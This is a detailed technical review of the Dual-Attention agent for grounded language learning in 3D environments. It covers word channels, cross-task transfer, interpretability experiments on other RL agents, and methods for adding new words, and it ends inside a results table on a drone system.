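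The answer probabilities have one entry per word. A policy that receives them could learn to treat torches and pillars differently, and a new word would add an input for which it has no trained weights. The policy therefore treats all words the same only if it does not receive these probabilities or has learned to ignore them. They are of little use for navigation, since the map already shows where to go.

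The task flag seems to matter little. When trained with auxiliary labels, the agent reached the right object in the easy room 96% of the time with or without the flag. This may be because the agent can always walk to the object first, which completes the task in a navigation episode and still lets it answer afterwards in a question episode.

### Rewards, correct answers and optional labels

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues train the whole network jointly, with different signals for actions and answers. For actions they use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. In each round, eight copies of the agent play for 128 steps each, and the network trains four times on the resulting 1,024 frames. Training for 10 million frames takes about 9,800 rounds. PPO makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the network had estimated, and less likely if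 the return was lower. It also limits the change per round: once an action's probability has moved by 20%, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the training objective.

If the policy receives only the map, the reward for "Go to the red pillar" directly affects only the channels of the words in that instruction. The "torch" channel may still change indirectly, because all channels share the earlier layers. A single instruction cannot separate "red" from "pillar", because the map depends on the sum of their channels and would be the same if they swapped contents. Separating them requires other instructions, such as "Go to the red torch" or "Go to the pillar".

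Training compares the agent's answer probabilities with the correct word c and minimises the cross-entropy loss −log a_c, which is large when the agent gives the correct word a low probability. The agent therefore does not have to discover correct answers by trial and error. It uses the reward for a correct answer mainly to learn when to answer and how to get a good view first.

The answer loss can also give a channel its meaning. If we hold the map fixed, a training step pushes xᵢ(p) up or down in proportion to

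sᵢ m(p) (yᵢ − aᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for the correct word and 0 for all others. When the correct answer to "What color is the torch?" is "red", this raises the "red" channel, most of all in the cells where the map is high, and lowers the other colour channels there. The agent can therefore learn what red looks like from questions that never contain the word. An instruction can later switch on the same channel. But the signal is only as well aimed as the map, so the "torch" channel must already be roughly right for the "red" channel to learn from the torch.

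An optional third signal comes from auxiliary labels, which give the correct grid for a channel, with a 1 in each cell where the object or attribute is present and a 0 elsewhere. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues apply them to the channels of the words in the current sentence, again with a cross-entropy loss. The grids are the same size as the channels, so the channels serve as the predictions and the network needs no extra layers. According to the appendix, this is why the channels use a sigmoid, whose outputs can be read as probabilities. "Smallest" and "largest" have no labels because they compare an object with others.

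With auxiliary labels, the agent doesn't have to learn from rewards and answers what each channel should represent. A game can generate the labels automatically from the objects' positions, but in photographs of a real home, a person or another model would have to mark every torch and every red surface. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues trained every agent with and without the labels, so readers can separate the effect of the architecture from that of the labels.

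### What the policy receives in other designs

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues compared their agent with four others. In each, they replaced the five steps with an existing method of combining image and text and kept the rest of the agent as similar as possible. The methods differ in what they pass on to the policy:

| Method | What the policy receives about the scene and the sentence |
|---|---|
| Concatenation | All V channels, unchanged, followed by the bag of words and the sentence vector |
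| Gated-Attention | All V channels, each multiplied by an entry of the sentence vector: sᵢ xᵢ(p) |
| FiLM | All V channels, each scaled and shifted according to the sentence: γᵢ xᵢ(p) + βᵢ |
| PACMAN | Image features averaged over the last five frames, with more weight on frames that match the sentence |
| Dual-Attention | One attention map: m(p) |

Hermann and colleagues concatenated the image and the text into one long list. The policy's first layer computes weighted sums of this list, so the text can only shift each sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the image, as Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) point out in *FiLM*. The word "pillar" cannot make the first layer give the "pillar" channel more weight, so later layers have to learn how the words and the image interact.

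The 2017 Gated-Attention agent of Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues multiplies each channel by a number between 0 and 1, which a sigmoid produces from the sentence. This can nearly switch off channels irrelevant to the sentence. But the policy still receives a separate grid for each channel and has separate weights for each. Each grid has 153 cells and the policy's first layer has 128 units, so each channel requires 19,584 weights. A new "lamp" channel would add 19,584 untrained weights, and the policy would have to learn to walk towards lamps even if the channel marked them perfectly. The Dual-Attention agent uses 19,584 weights for the map regardless of how many words there are.

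FiLM (feature-wise linear modulation) is more general. The network uses the sentence to compute a scale γᵢ and a shift βᵢ for each channel. Neither has a fixed range, so the network can amplify a channel, switch it off or reverse its sign. Setting every γᵢ to 1 leaves only the shift, as in concatenation. Setting every βᵢ to 0 and keeping γᵢ between 0 and 1 gives the gate of the 2017 agent, and further restricting γᵢ to either 0 or 1 gives the bag-of-words step of the Dual-Attention agent.

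Perez and colleagues designed FiLM to answer questions about still images of simple shapes, and it answered 97.7% of them correctly. Their network applied FiLM in four successive blocks, so later convolutions could build on the altered channels. The network relied mostly on the areas around the relevant objects, even though it had no attention map. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues applied FiLM only once, after the last convolution, so their comparison gives little evidence of how the full design would perform in the Doom room.

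PACMAN differs even more from its original. In *Embodied Question Answering* (2017), a planner chooses a movement, a controller decides whether to repeat it up to five times, and a separate module answers the question at the end. According to *Shifting the Baseline* (2018), this last module compares each of the last five images with the question using a dot product, turns the similarities into weights and combines the weighted images with the question to predict an answer. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues reused this module but fed the weighted image features to the policy.

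These weights select moments in time, while those of the Dual-Attention agent select places in the image. Five successive frames usually look much alike, so changing the instruction from "Go to the red pillar" to "Go to the blue torch" will barely change their weighted average. The original planner received the question directly, so a poor navigation score for this version is weak evidence against PACMAN.

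The concatenation, Gated-Attention and FiLM agents also have V channels, which learn to mark the same words when trained with auxiliary labels. Even with these labels, no baseline reached the right object more than 39% of the time on instructions containing "red" or "pillar", words that had appeared in training only in questions and answers. Labelled channels are evidently not enough if the policy can treat each one differently. But the Dual-Attention agent also uses the bag of words to switch channels on, whereas Gated-Attention and FiLM use a sentence vector, which may represent a familiar word badly in an unfamiliar kind of sentence. None of the four baselines combines the bag-of-words switch with a policy that receives all the channels, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the switch from that of reducing the channels to a single map.

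## Whether each channel comes to stand for its word

The Dual-Attention agent's design assigns each channel to a word, but training determines what the channel contains. The evidence that trained channels match their words dates from 2017 to 2020 and consists of pictures of the channels and success rates on held-out sentences. Researchers have tested channels in other agents more directly, by changing them and recording what the agents did.

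### Gates for armour, skull keys and pillars

The 2017 Gated-Attention agent has 64 channels and multiplies each by its own number, called a gate. No channel is assigned to a word in advance. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues compared this agent with one that concatenated image and text, on both the 55 training instructions and the 15 new combinations. They used the easy and hard rooms and also a medium one, where objects are placed at random but always in view.

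| Room | Gated-Attention, practised | Gated-Attention, new | Concatenation, practised | Concatenation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 81% | 100% | 80% |
| Medium | 89% | 75% | 80% | 54% |
| Hard | 83% | 73% | 24% | 12% |

The medium room offers the best evidence that gating helps with recombination, because the gating agent's lead over the concatenation agent grows from 9 points on practised instructions to 21 on new ones. The lead on new combinations is largest in the hard room, but the concatenation agent scored only 24% there on the instructions it had practised, little more than the 20% expected from random choice, so it had learned almost nothing it could recombine. In the easy room, both agents mastered their training instructions and did equally well on the new ones.

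Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues also plotted the gates for each instruction. Gate 18 was high when the instruction named armour, gate 8 when it named a skull key and gate 36 when it named a pillar. The held-back instructions followed the same pattern. No gate was high for all the instructions that said only "object", which makes sense because the word names no particular type. They concluded that the agent was learning to recognise colours and types.

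However, the agent computes its gates from the instruction alone. The plot therefore shows that the agent opens a particular channel for "armour", but not what that channel responds to in the image.

### Learning "red" from questions and using it in instructions

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues tested the Dual-Attention agent on the harder problem of cross-task transfer. They trained it on 42 instructions and 21 questions, then tested it on 28 instructions containing "red" or "pillar" and 8 questions containing "blue" or "torch". The first two words never appeared in the training instructions, and the last two never appeared in the training questions.

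| Room | Auxiliary labels | Instructions: Dual-Attention | Instructions: best other agent | Questions: Dual-Attention | Questions: best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | no | 86% | 33% | 53% | 33% |
| Easy | yes | 96% | 35% | 58% | 33% |
| Hard | no | 86% | 29% | 38% | 33% |
| Hard | yes | 82% | 39% | 59% | 33% |

The easy room gives the cleaner comparison because the concatenation, Gated-Attention and FiLM agents all reached at least 97% there on the sentences they had practised, according to training scores that Chaplot, Lee and colleagues added in 2020. Their low test scores therefore come from the unfamiliar use of a word. In the hard room, the four baselines that combine image and text reached only 44% to 71% in training, compared with 85% to 90% for the Dual-Attention agent, so some of the test gap there reflects how well each agent had learned the training tasks.

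The results for questions are much weaker. Only the Dual-Attention agent beat the text-only agent's 33% in any row. In the hard room without labels, it did so by just five points, which is little evidence that "blue" and "torch" had carried over from instructions to questions.

The baselines may also have failed for reasons that have little to do with vision. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues expect an ordinary agent that has encountered "pillar" only in instructions to walk in response to any sentence containing the word, and never to answer. The FiLM agent's 3% on test questions in the hard room without labels fits this account, since even blindly guessing a plausible word scores far higher. But the published scores do not separate wrong answers from missing ones.

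Chaplot, Lee and colleagues also removed parts of their agent one at a time in the easy room:

| Version of the agent | Instructions, no labels | Instructions, labels | Questions, no labels | Questions, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86% | 96% | 53% | 58% |
| Without the bag-of-words switch | 14% | 16% | 25% | 38% |
| Without the attention map | 20% | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Without the sentence-vector weighting | 80% | 97% | 33% | 15% |
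| Without the reward for getting closer | 82% | 93% | 49% | 51% |
| Trained on one task only | 63% | 91% | 31% | 34% |

They conclude that the bag-of-words switch and the attention map contribute most. This is true of performance, but it is little evidence of what the channels contain. Without the switch, the map is a sum of all the channels and is therefore the same for every instruction. The policy could not use such a map to identify which object to approach, even if every channel matched its word perfectly. The sentence-vector weighting matters for questions and hardly at all for instructions, as expected from its role in choosing the answer.

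### How far an agent gets by ignoring the new word

Of the 28 test instructions, 25 contain another descriptive word that the agent has practised in instructions. An agent that does not know what "red" means can still respond to "Go to the red keycard" by going to a keycard, and will often be right.

The room's objects make it possible to estimate how often. The instructions distinguish 18 kinds of object: six torches, four pillars, three keycards, three skull keys and two suits of armour. Suppose that each episode contains one object that fits the instruction and four different kinds drawn at random from those that do not. For the red keycard, 17 kinds remain, of which two are keycards. Neither appears in 57% of rooms, so the agent is certain to be right. One appears in 38%, which leaves an even chance, and both appear in 4%, which leaves one chance in three. Altogether the agent succeeds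 78% of the time. The same calculation for other instructions gives:

| Test instruction | Practised words | Expected success if the agent ignores the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red pillar | none | 20% |
| Go to the red torch | "torch" | 59% |
| Go to the tall pillar | "tall" | 67% |
| Go to the red keycard | "keycard" | 78% |
| Go to the tall green pillar | "tall", "green" | 88% |

The average is 67% over the 26 test instructions that do not mention "largest" or "smallest". This estimate assumes random draws and an agent that follows the practised words perfectly. It can be checked against the last row of the ablation table, where the agent trained on instructions alone, without labels, succeeded on 63% of the test instructions despite never receiving any information about what "red" or "pillar" means.

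The design makes it easy to ignore a word, because an untrained channel with roughly the same value everywhere leaves the map unchanged. If an agent relies on a sentence vector instead, one unfamiliar word can alter the whole vector. This may explain much of why the baselines scored only about a third.

Comparing 86% with 33% therefore overstates how much the Dual-Attention agent transferred from questions to instructions. A better comparison is between the agent trained on instructions alone, at 63%, and the one trained on both tasks, at 86%. The 23-point gain is still substantial, and it puts the agent well above the estimated score for ignoring the new words. Its "red" and "pillar" channels must have acquired some of their meaning from questions and answers. The gain's reliability is uncertain because the paper gives only one figure per version, with no range over repeated training runs.

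Auxiliary labels raise the score of the agent trained only on instructions from 63% to 91%. Since its training sentences never contain "red" or "pillar", the extra knowledge can only have come from the labels. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the labels for the single-task agents cover the words in the test set. With labels, adding the question task raises the score by only another five points, to 96%. The labelled results mostly show that the network can learn to reproduce a supplied grid and that the policy can act on it. The unlabelled results test whether words, rewards and answers can align the channels by themselves.

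Labels help much less with questions. The agent trained only on questions scored 34% with labels and 31% without, while the agent trained on both tasks with labels scored 58%. A good "torch" channel is evidently not enough to answer "What color is the torch?". One possible reason is that the recurrent network that produces the sentence vector never receives the word "torch" as input in single-task training, but does receive it in instructions in multitask training.

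### Pictures of seven channels

As evidence that training aligns the channels, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues displayed the channels for seven words on a single game frame, from one agent trained with labels and one trained without. The labelled agent's channels closely matched the labels, and the unlabelled agent's channels also marked the right objects. In both agents, the "smallest" channel marked the smallest object in view, although neither had received labels for that word.

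This is the most direct evidence that a channel can come to stand for its word without labels, and it is consistent with the 23-point gain on instructions. But a single frame may not show whether two concepts have been confused. If the only red object in view is also the only torch, the "red" and "torch" channels should look the same, even if training had swapped them. The mistake would show only in rooms with a blue torch or a red pillar.

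A score over many frames would settle this better. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) mentions Network Dissection, an established method that measures how closely a network's hidden units match visual concepts labelled by people. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues report no such score for their channels, although the game already supplied the labels needed. The same comparison could have covered the channels for "go", "to" and "the", whose contents their paper does not discuss.

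Pictures have misled researchers about other agents. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how people use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to influence an agent's decision. They found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute, and they recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent but not to explain it. A channel picture is stronger evidence because it shows numbers that the agent computes, whereas a saliency map estimates influence from outside. But a channel picture still can't show what the agent would do if those numbers were different.

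### From the Doom room to a house

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues repeated the cross-task test in House3D, a simulator of furnished homes, this time without labels. They used one house, started the agent at the same place each time and gave the furniture new colours in every episode. The agent practised 22 instructions without "red" or "bed" and 7 questions without "blue" or "sofa". The test had 11 instructions and only 2 questions.

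| Agent | Instructions, practised | Instructions, test | Questions, practised | Questions, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 63% | 33% | 22% | 23% |
| Gated-Attention | 98% | 20% | 92% | 3% |
| FiLM | 99% | 37% | 92% | 24% |
| Dual-Attention | 99% | 47% | 89% | 29% |

The Dual-Attention agent again came first, but by only ten points on instructions and five on questions. The paper calls this a considerable margin, which overstates the difference. The text-only agent scored 33% on test instructions without visual input, presumably because the furniture stays in the same places.

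An agent could also do well in this house by ignoring the new word. Five of the eleven test instructions combine "red" with furniture the agent already knows from other instructions, such as "red refrigerator". If the house has only one refrigerator, "red" adds nothing. An agent that followed the known word in these five instructions and failed the other six would score 45%. The House3D result is therefore weak evidence that the "red" and "bed" channels had come to represent those words.

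Chaplot later used a different kind of modularity for longer journeys through buildings (*Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents*, 2021). These agents combine learned modules with an explicit map of their surroundings, which they use to plan and explore.

### Blinding an agent to one kind of obstacle

Testing for the strong form of interpretability means changing part of the network, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats as a way to distinguish a mechanism from a correlation. Researchers have run several such causal tests on agents trained by reinforcement learning from pixels, but none of those agents had built-in channels for words.

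In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game in which the player must reach a coin while dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies. In the third of the network's five convolutional layers, they found weighted combinations of channels that responded to particular kinds of object. They then edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to buzzsaws and let it play 10,000 levels.

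After the edit, the share of levels that the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. This is strong evidence for the label "buzzsaw". But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible without editing the network, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edited agent was therefore still detecting many buzzsaws in some other way.

Hilton and colleagues also found that features were more readable in agents trained on more varied levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's main features made sense. The average was 20% with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The judgments were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues consider the link between variety and readability "highly unproven". If the link holds for other agents, though, training in a single house with a fixed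 starting point is poorly suited to producing readable channels.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

The closest test of the claims about word channels comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which examined a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

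The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of 16 by 16 cells. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and identified 11 that seemed to track the cheese. They then replaced the contents of those 11 with their contents from a different maze. If the channels represent only the location of the cheese, the replacement should change the agent's behaviour only if the cheese is in a different place in the second maze.

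They tested this in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. Replacing the channels' contents with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most probable move in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The channels thus mainly carry the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests that they also carry something else about the maze.

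Mini and colleagues could also steer the agent by hand. When they set just one of that layer's 32,768 values, a single cell in one channel, to a high value, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move along the direct path to a target square. Averaged over all squares of small mazes, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing real cheese on the square worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

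In both games, the researchers found a part that did what its label predicted, but other parts did the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as a general limit of the method: an analysis can identify a real cause of a behaviour without showing whether that cause is sufficient or one of several that act together.

### A plan laid out in channels

The most thorough test uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a trained agent represents a plan that can be used to predict its moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then located this plan in individual channels. A "box right" channel, for example, is active at the squares from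 which the agent plans to push a box to the right.

They inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, classified 59 as part of the plan, and found no clear pattern in 21 of the others. When they repeatedly erased what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased the other 37. The larger number of plan channels does not explain this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%.

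Next, they edited the channels for box and agent movements to make the agent choose a different move, and succeeded in 88.1% of cases. For box movements alone, the figure was 86.3%, compared with 82.5% for a probe, a predictor trained to read the plan from all the channels together. For the agent's own movements, it was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. They found the same kinds of channels in four more networks they had trained separately.

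So channels can acquire clear, causally effective meanings even when no designer assigns them. But training did not give each meaning a single channel. The Sokoban agent has three to six box channels for each direction, which makes replacing one inconvenient.

### What to edit in the Dual-Attention agent

The Dual-Attention agent should be easier to test than any of these, because its policy gets information about the scene mainly through the map. Its equations guarantee that a channel has some effect when its word occurs in the instruction, but not that the effect matches the word.

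Suppose a room contains a red torch, a blue torch and a red pillar, and the instruction is "Go to the red torch". With the "red" channel set to zero, the agent should go to either torch but still avoid the pillar. If it also starts going to the pillar, the "red" channel was helping to identify torches. Setting the channel for "the" to zero should change nothing. If it makes the agent miss its target, that channel was helping to represent other words.

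Chaplot, Lee and colleagues report no such edits to their trained channels. In their closest experiment, they attach new channels from outside detectors, which tests whether the policy can follow a correct channel but not whether training produces one.

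## Adding a word the agent was never trained on

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues suggest that a user who wants the Dual-Attention agent to find a new kind of object should train a detector for it and attach the detector's output as an extra channel. The policy would need no more practice. Their reasoning has five premises:

1. Each concept has its own channel.
2. The policy gets its information about the scene and the sentence only from the attention map.
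3. A detector can supply a channel for the new word that is compatible with the trained channels.
4. The agent combines concepts by a fixed rule, which is to add up their channels.
5. Acting on the new thing requires no behaviour that the agent has not already learned.

If all five hold, the agent can follow instructions containing the new word as soon as the detector is in place.

The first premise matters only when an instruction mixes new and old words. For "Go to the lamp", the agent needs a correct "lamp" channel, which the detector supplies. For "Go to the blue lamp", it also needs a trained channel that marks blue things. The fourth premise covers such combinations, though words like "not" and "left of" need more than addition.

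### Detectors for "red" and "pillar"

To test the idea, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues trained an agent on the 42 instructions that contain neither "red" nor "pillar", and on no questions. They gave it auxiliary labels only for the words in those instructions, so nothing in its training indicated what "red" or "pillar" refers to. Then, without training the agent further, they resized the outputs of two detectors to match the trained channels' grid, appended them to those channels, and added "red" and "pillar" to the bag of words in the matching positions. The GRU also needs a list of numbers for each word it reads, so they gave the new words random numbers.

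| Instruction | Easy room | Hard room | Estimate if the agent ignores the new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the pillar | 100% | 71% | 20% |
| Go to the red object | 99% | 89% | 20% |
| Go to the red pillar | 99% | 82% | 20% |
| Go to the tall/short pillar | 99% | 68% | 67% |
| Go to the (known colour) pillar | 100% | 79% | 67% |
| Go to the red (known object) | 100% | 93% | 76% |
| Go to the tall/short red pillar | 99% | 88% | 61% |
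| Go to the largest/smallest red object | 95% | 69% | – |

The last column uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for the cross-task test. The easy-room scores are far above the estimates in that column. In the hard room, the first three instructions give the clearest evidence, because an agent that ignored the new words would succeed only 20% of the time. The 68% for tall and short pillars is much less informative, because an agent that navigated perfectly could do as well by going to any tall or short object.

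However, the agent does not navigate the hard room perfectly. The agent trained on both tasks with labels got only 90% of its practised sentences right there, and 82% of its test instructions. The eight hard-room scores in the table average 80%, so much of the shortfall may come from searching the room rather than from the new channels. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues do not report how the agent with the new channels scored on practised instructions in the hard room, which would settle the question.

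In the 2020 version of the paper, Chaplot, Lee and colleagues give results only for the easy room. That version has no scores below 95% for instructions of these eight forms, whereas the 2019 version has three below 72%. The eight forms also leave out 12 of the 28 test instructions, including "Go to the tall green pillar" and "Go to the short red torch".

### Success that follows from the design

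The policy cannot distinguish a supplied channel from a trained one. Let d(p) be the value of the pillar detector's grid at cell p. For "Go to the pillar", the attention map is

m(p) = exp(Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ(p) + d(p)) / Σ_q exp(Σᵢ bᵢ xᵢ(q) + d(q))

where i runs over the old words. If the detector marks pillars just as the "torch" channel marks torches, an agent that can reach torches can also reach pillars. The experiment mainly confirms that the parts fit together as the equations imply.

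The equation also shows why the agent does not forget. For an instruction without the new word, the new channel's entry in the bag of words is 0, so the channel drops out. The old weights have not changed, so the map is exactly what it was before. Fine-tuning does not guarantee this, because it changes weights that the old instructions also use.

Both results depend on the second premise. If the policy also receives the answer probabilities, each new word adds 128 untrained weights and changes the probabilities of the old words, because a softmax divides a fixed total among all of them. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues mention no new policy weights in this experiment. Either the policy did not receive the probabilities, or it received them without the entries for the new words.

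Even a policy that receives only the map may treat objects differently, because the map shows how many cells each object fills. A pillar may fill more cells than a keycard at the same distance, so a policy that has learned to judge distance from the size of the bright patch could misjudge how far away a pillar is. This might explain why the hard-room agent did better with "Go to the red object" (89%) than with "Go to the pillar" (71%), since most red objects in the room are of types it had practised approaching. But it also reached red pillars 82% of the time, so size and shape are at best part of the explanation.

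### The work left to the detectors

Chaplot, Lee and colleagues "assume access to two object detectors", so recognising red things and pillars was not part of the test. They do not say in either version of the paper whether they trained these detectors or took the objects' positions from the game, as they did for the auxiliary labels.

The scores suggest that the detectors were almost perfect in the easy room. Suppose that a detector always marks the pillar but also marks each of the other four objects with probability f, and that the agent goes to one of the marked objects at random. Its success rate is then

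(1 − (1 − f)⁵) / (5f)

which is 82% for f = 0.1 and 98% for f = 0.01. To score at least 99.5%, which rounds to the reported 100%, the detector could wrongly mark only about one object in 400. Momentary errors would matter less, since the agent sees many frames on its way.

In the easy room, the earlier agent that trained on instructions alone, with labels for "red" and "pillar", succeeded on 91% of the test instructions, while the agent with detectors succeeded on 95% to 100%. The two sets of instructions are not quite the same, but this result also suggests that the detectors were at least as accurate as channels that the network learned from labels.

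A detector's output must also have the right scale. Channels trained with auxiliary labels range from 0 to 1, which is also a natural format for a detector. Without labels, the agent could learn a "tall" channel whose values differ by only 0.2 between tall and short objects. If a pillar detector with values of 0 and 1 were added to this agent, a tall pillar would get only 1.22 times the weight of a short one, instead of 2.72 times. The agent might then reliably go to pillars but often choose one of the wrong size. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues tried detectors only on an agent trained with labels, not on one that had learned its channels by itself.

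They also didn't give the detectors to any other agent. The policies of the concatenation, Gated-Attention and FiLM agents would have no trained weights for a new channel, but one might get around this by changing "pillar" to "torch" in the instruction and overwriting the "torch" channel with the pillar detector's grid. If the agent had trained with labels, its policy would then receive much the same input as when it goes to a torch. This would fail for an instruction that mentions both objects, but it could work for all the pillar instructions in the table. Without a comparison with these agents, it is unclear how much of the success depends on the attention map and how much on having labelled channels.

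Training a detector also takes work, which the experiment leaves out. One chapter of Chaplot's 2021 thesis addresses this with a "semantic curiosity" policy, in which an agent explores in ways that help it learn object detection.

### Why questions are harder to extend

The agent in this experiment learned only to follow instructions, so the results do not show that a detector can add a word to question answering. The equations suggest that doing so would require more than a detector.

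The probability of answer i depends on sᵢ, its entry in the sentence vector. This entry comes from the 32 numbers h that the GRU outputs after reading the question:

sᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + cᵢ)

Each word has its own 32 weights wᵢ and constant cᵢ. For a colour word, training adjusts them so that sᵢ is high when the question asks for a colour. A new word has no trained values for these 33 numbers. If they are all 0, sᵢ is 0 for every question, and the new word can never be more probable than any other answer. Even with a perfect "red" channel, the agent could look at a red torch and not answer "red". If the numbers are random, sᵢ may be high for the wrong questions.

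A new word can also cause errors in question answering. For "What color is the pillar?", the detector puts the pillar on the map correctly, but the GRU receives random numbers for "pillar", which may change the sentence vector so much that it no longer favours colours. This is harmless in navigation because the sentence vector has no effect on the map, but the earlier ablation showed that answers depend heavily on this vector.

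A simple fix may be to set the 33 numbers for the new word, "red", to the average of those for "green", "blue" and "yellow", because any question that could be answered with "green" could also be answered with "red". Someone would have to tell the system that "red" is a colour, and Chaplot, Lee and colleagues did not try this.

### What the designers can fairly claim

A user can add a word to the agent's instruction vocabulary without giving the agent any more frames of practice. The agent keeps all its old abilities and can immediately combine the new word with known ones. The results for red torches and green pillars support this last point.

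The fifth premise limits where these benefits apply, as Chaplot, Lee and colleagues recognise when they require that navigation stay equally complex. If a new lamp is in another room, behind a closed door, even a perfect "lamp" channel is blank until the agent gets there, and the policy has never learned to open doors. Because a detector only locates objects in the current image, it does not help the agent decide where to search or what to do with an object after reaching it.

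The main alternative is for the agent to practise with the new word, which can take a long time. Hermann and colleagues found that an agent starting from scratch needed thousands of episodes before it showed any sign of learning a word, although it spent much of this time learning to see and move. Other researchers have tried to add words to a trained agent from a handful of examples, without a finished detector.

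### Learning a name from a single introduction

In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, the agent learns a name by storing it in memory with what it saw at the time. When it looks at an object in the first phase of an episode, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax". The memory has two columns, and at every time step the agent writes an encoding of the text into one and an encoding of the image into the other. Later, when the instruction is "Pick up a dax", the agent searches the text column for similar entries and retrieves the image encodings stored beside them. The policy can then use these encodings to choose among the objects in view.

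No weights change when the agent learns the name, and no part of the network is reserved for "dax" in advance. But the agent first has to learn how to use its memory, which took a billion time steps of training, 20 times as many as the Dual-Attention agent had in the hard room. In each episode, the researchers drew three objects from a set of 30 and gave them new nonsense names. After training, the agent picked up the right object 98% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. A transformer, which can look back over earlier time steps, did equally well. Both did no better than chance unless they were also trained to reconstruct the images and text they received.

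The researchers then tested the trained agent in unfamiliar situations, again without changing its weights:

- With ten objects that it had never encountered, it did almost as well as in training, provided that it had trained on at least 20 different objects.
- With more objects per room than in training, it did worse: about 70% with five objects and 50% with eight.
- When it had to pick up a different example of the category it had just heard named, it succeeded about 55% of the time. Training on this kind of task raised the score to 88% for new categories.

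The category test comes closest to adding a word to a vocabulary, because someone who names one lamp for a robot will expect it to recognise other lamps. The 55% on this test is not far above chance. A lamp detector would already have solved this problem, since it must recognise lamps in general.

The agent also learned to obey instructions that combined new names with permanent vocabulary, such as "put the dax in the box", where "put" and "box" kept their meanings throughout training and "dax" was new in each episode. It was almost perfect when its training had included putting newly named objects somewhere. When it had only practised lifting newly named objects and putting familiar ones somewhere, it made more errors but still did much better than chance. So an agent doesn't need separate channels for new and old words to combine them.

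However, a name lasts only until the end of the episode, so the agent has no reason to retain it. The researchers suggest that stored pairs of images and text could later be used for permanent learning, but they leave this for future work. The method was also less reliable in a second game environment, where the agent had to choose between two objects. The memory agent averaged 80% in training and 65% with new objects, compared with 50% for random choice.

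Examples can also stay available for longer than an episode. *Learning to Learn Words from Visual Scenes* (Surís, Epstein and colleagues, 2019) trained a network to fill in a missing word in a caption by pointing to the same word in another picture's caption. To add a word, a user adds a captioned picture to the set of examples. On kitchen videos, the best version identified new words 75% of the time when the examples contained as many distractors as relevant items, and 67% with twice as many distractors. A comparable network without this training scored 63% and 58%. These results suggest that each new word becomes harder to pick out as the set of examples grows, although the network does not act.

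### A drone with a database of photographs

*Few-shot Object Grounding and Mapping for Natural Language Robot Instruction Following* (Blukis, Knepper and Artzi, 2020) describes a system that can replace the assumed detector with a few examples. The system flies a small drone according to instructions such as "turn left towards the globe". To add an object, a user puts five photographs of it and five phrases describing it into a database, and the system's weights stay the same.

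The system first finds the phrases in the instruction that refer to objects. It compares each phrase r with the phrases in the database to estimate the probability P(o | r) that it refers to object o. A second network draws boxes around possible objects in the camera image, and the system compares each box b with the photographs to estimate P(b | o). It then scores how well the box matches the phrase:

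Align(b, r) = Σₒ P(b | o) P(o | r)

Suppose the phrase "the globe" refers to the globe with probability 0.9 and to a planter with probability 0.1. If P(b | o) for a box is 0.7 for the globe and 0.2 for the planter, that box's score is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. The system traces the outline of the object in each box and projects that outline onto an overhead map of the area.

The system keeps the object's name from the policy by replacing every object phrase with the same placeholder before another network encodes the instruction. For example, "the globe" in "turn left towards the globe" becomes the placeholder. The resulting code can represent what to do at the object, and the system puts it on the map at the object's position. As in the Dual-Attention agent, the policy therefore does not depend on the object's identity, but its map contains more information. The map can show whether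 to fly towards an object or pass it on the left, and also shows objects that the instruction does not mention, which helps the drone avoid them.

Blukis and colleagues trained the policy entirely in simulation, by both imitation and reinforcement learning, on 41,508 pairs of instructions and demonstrations. They tested it on 63 instructions in places that contained only eight new objects. A flight counted as a success if it ended within 47 centimetres of where a human demonstration ended.

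| System | Trained on the new objects? | Real drone | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average movement | no | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| Earlier system | no | 3.2% | 27.0% |
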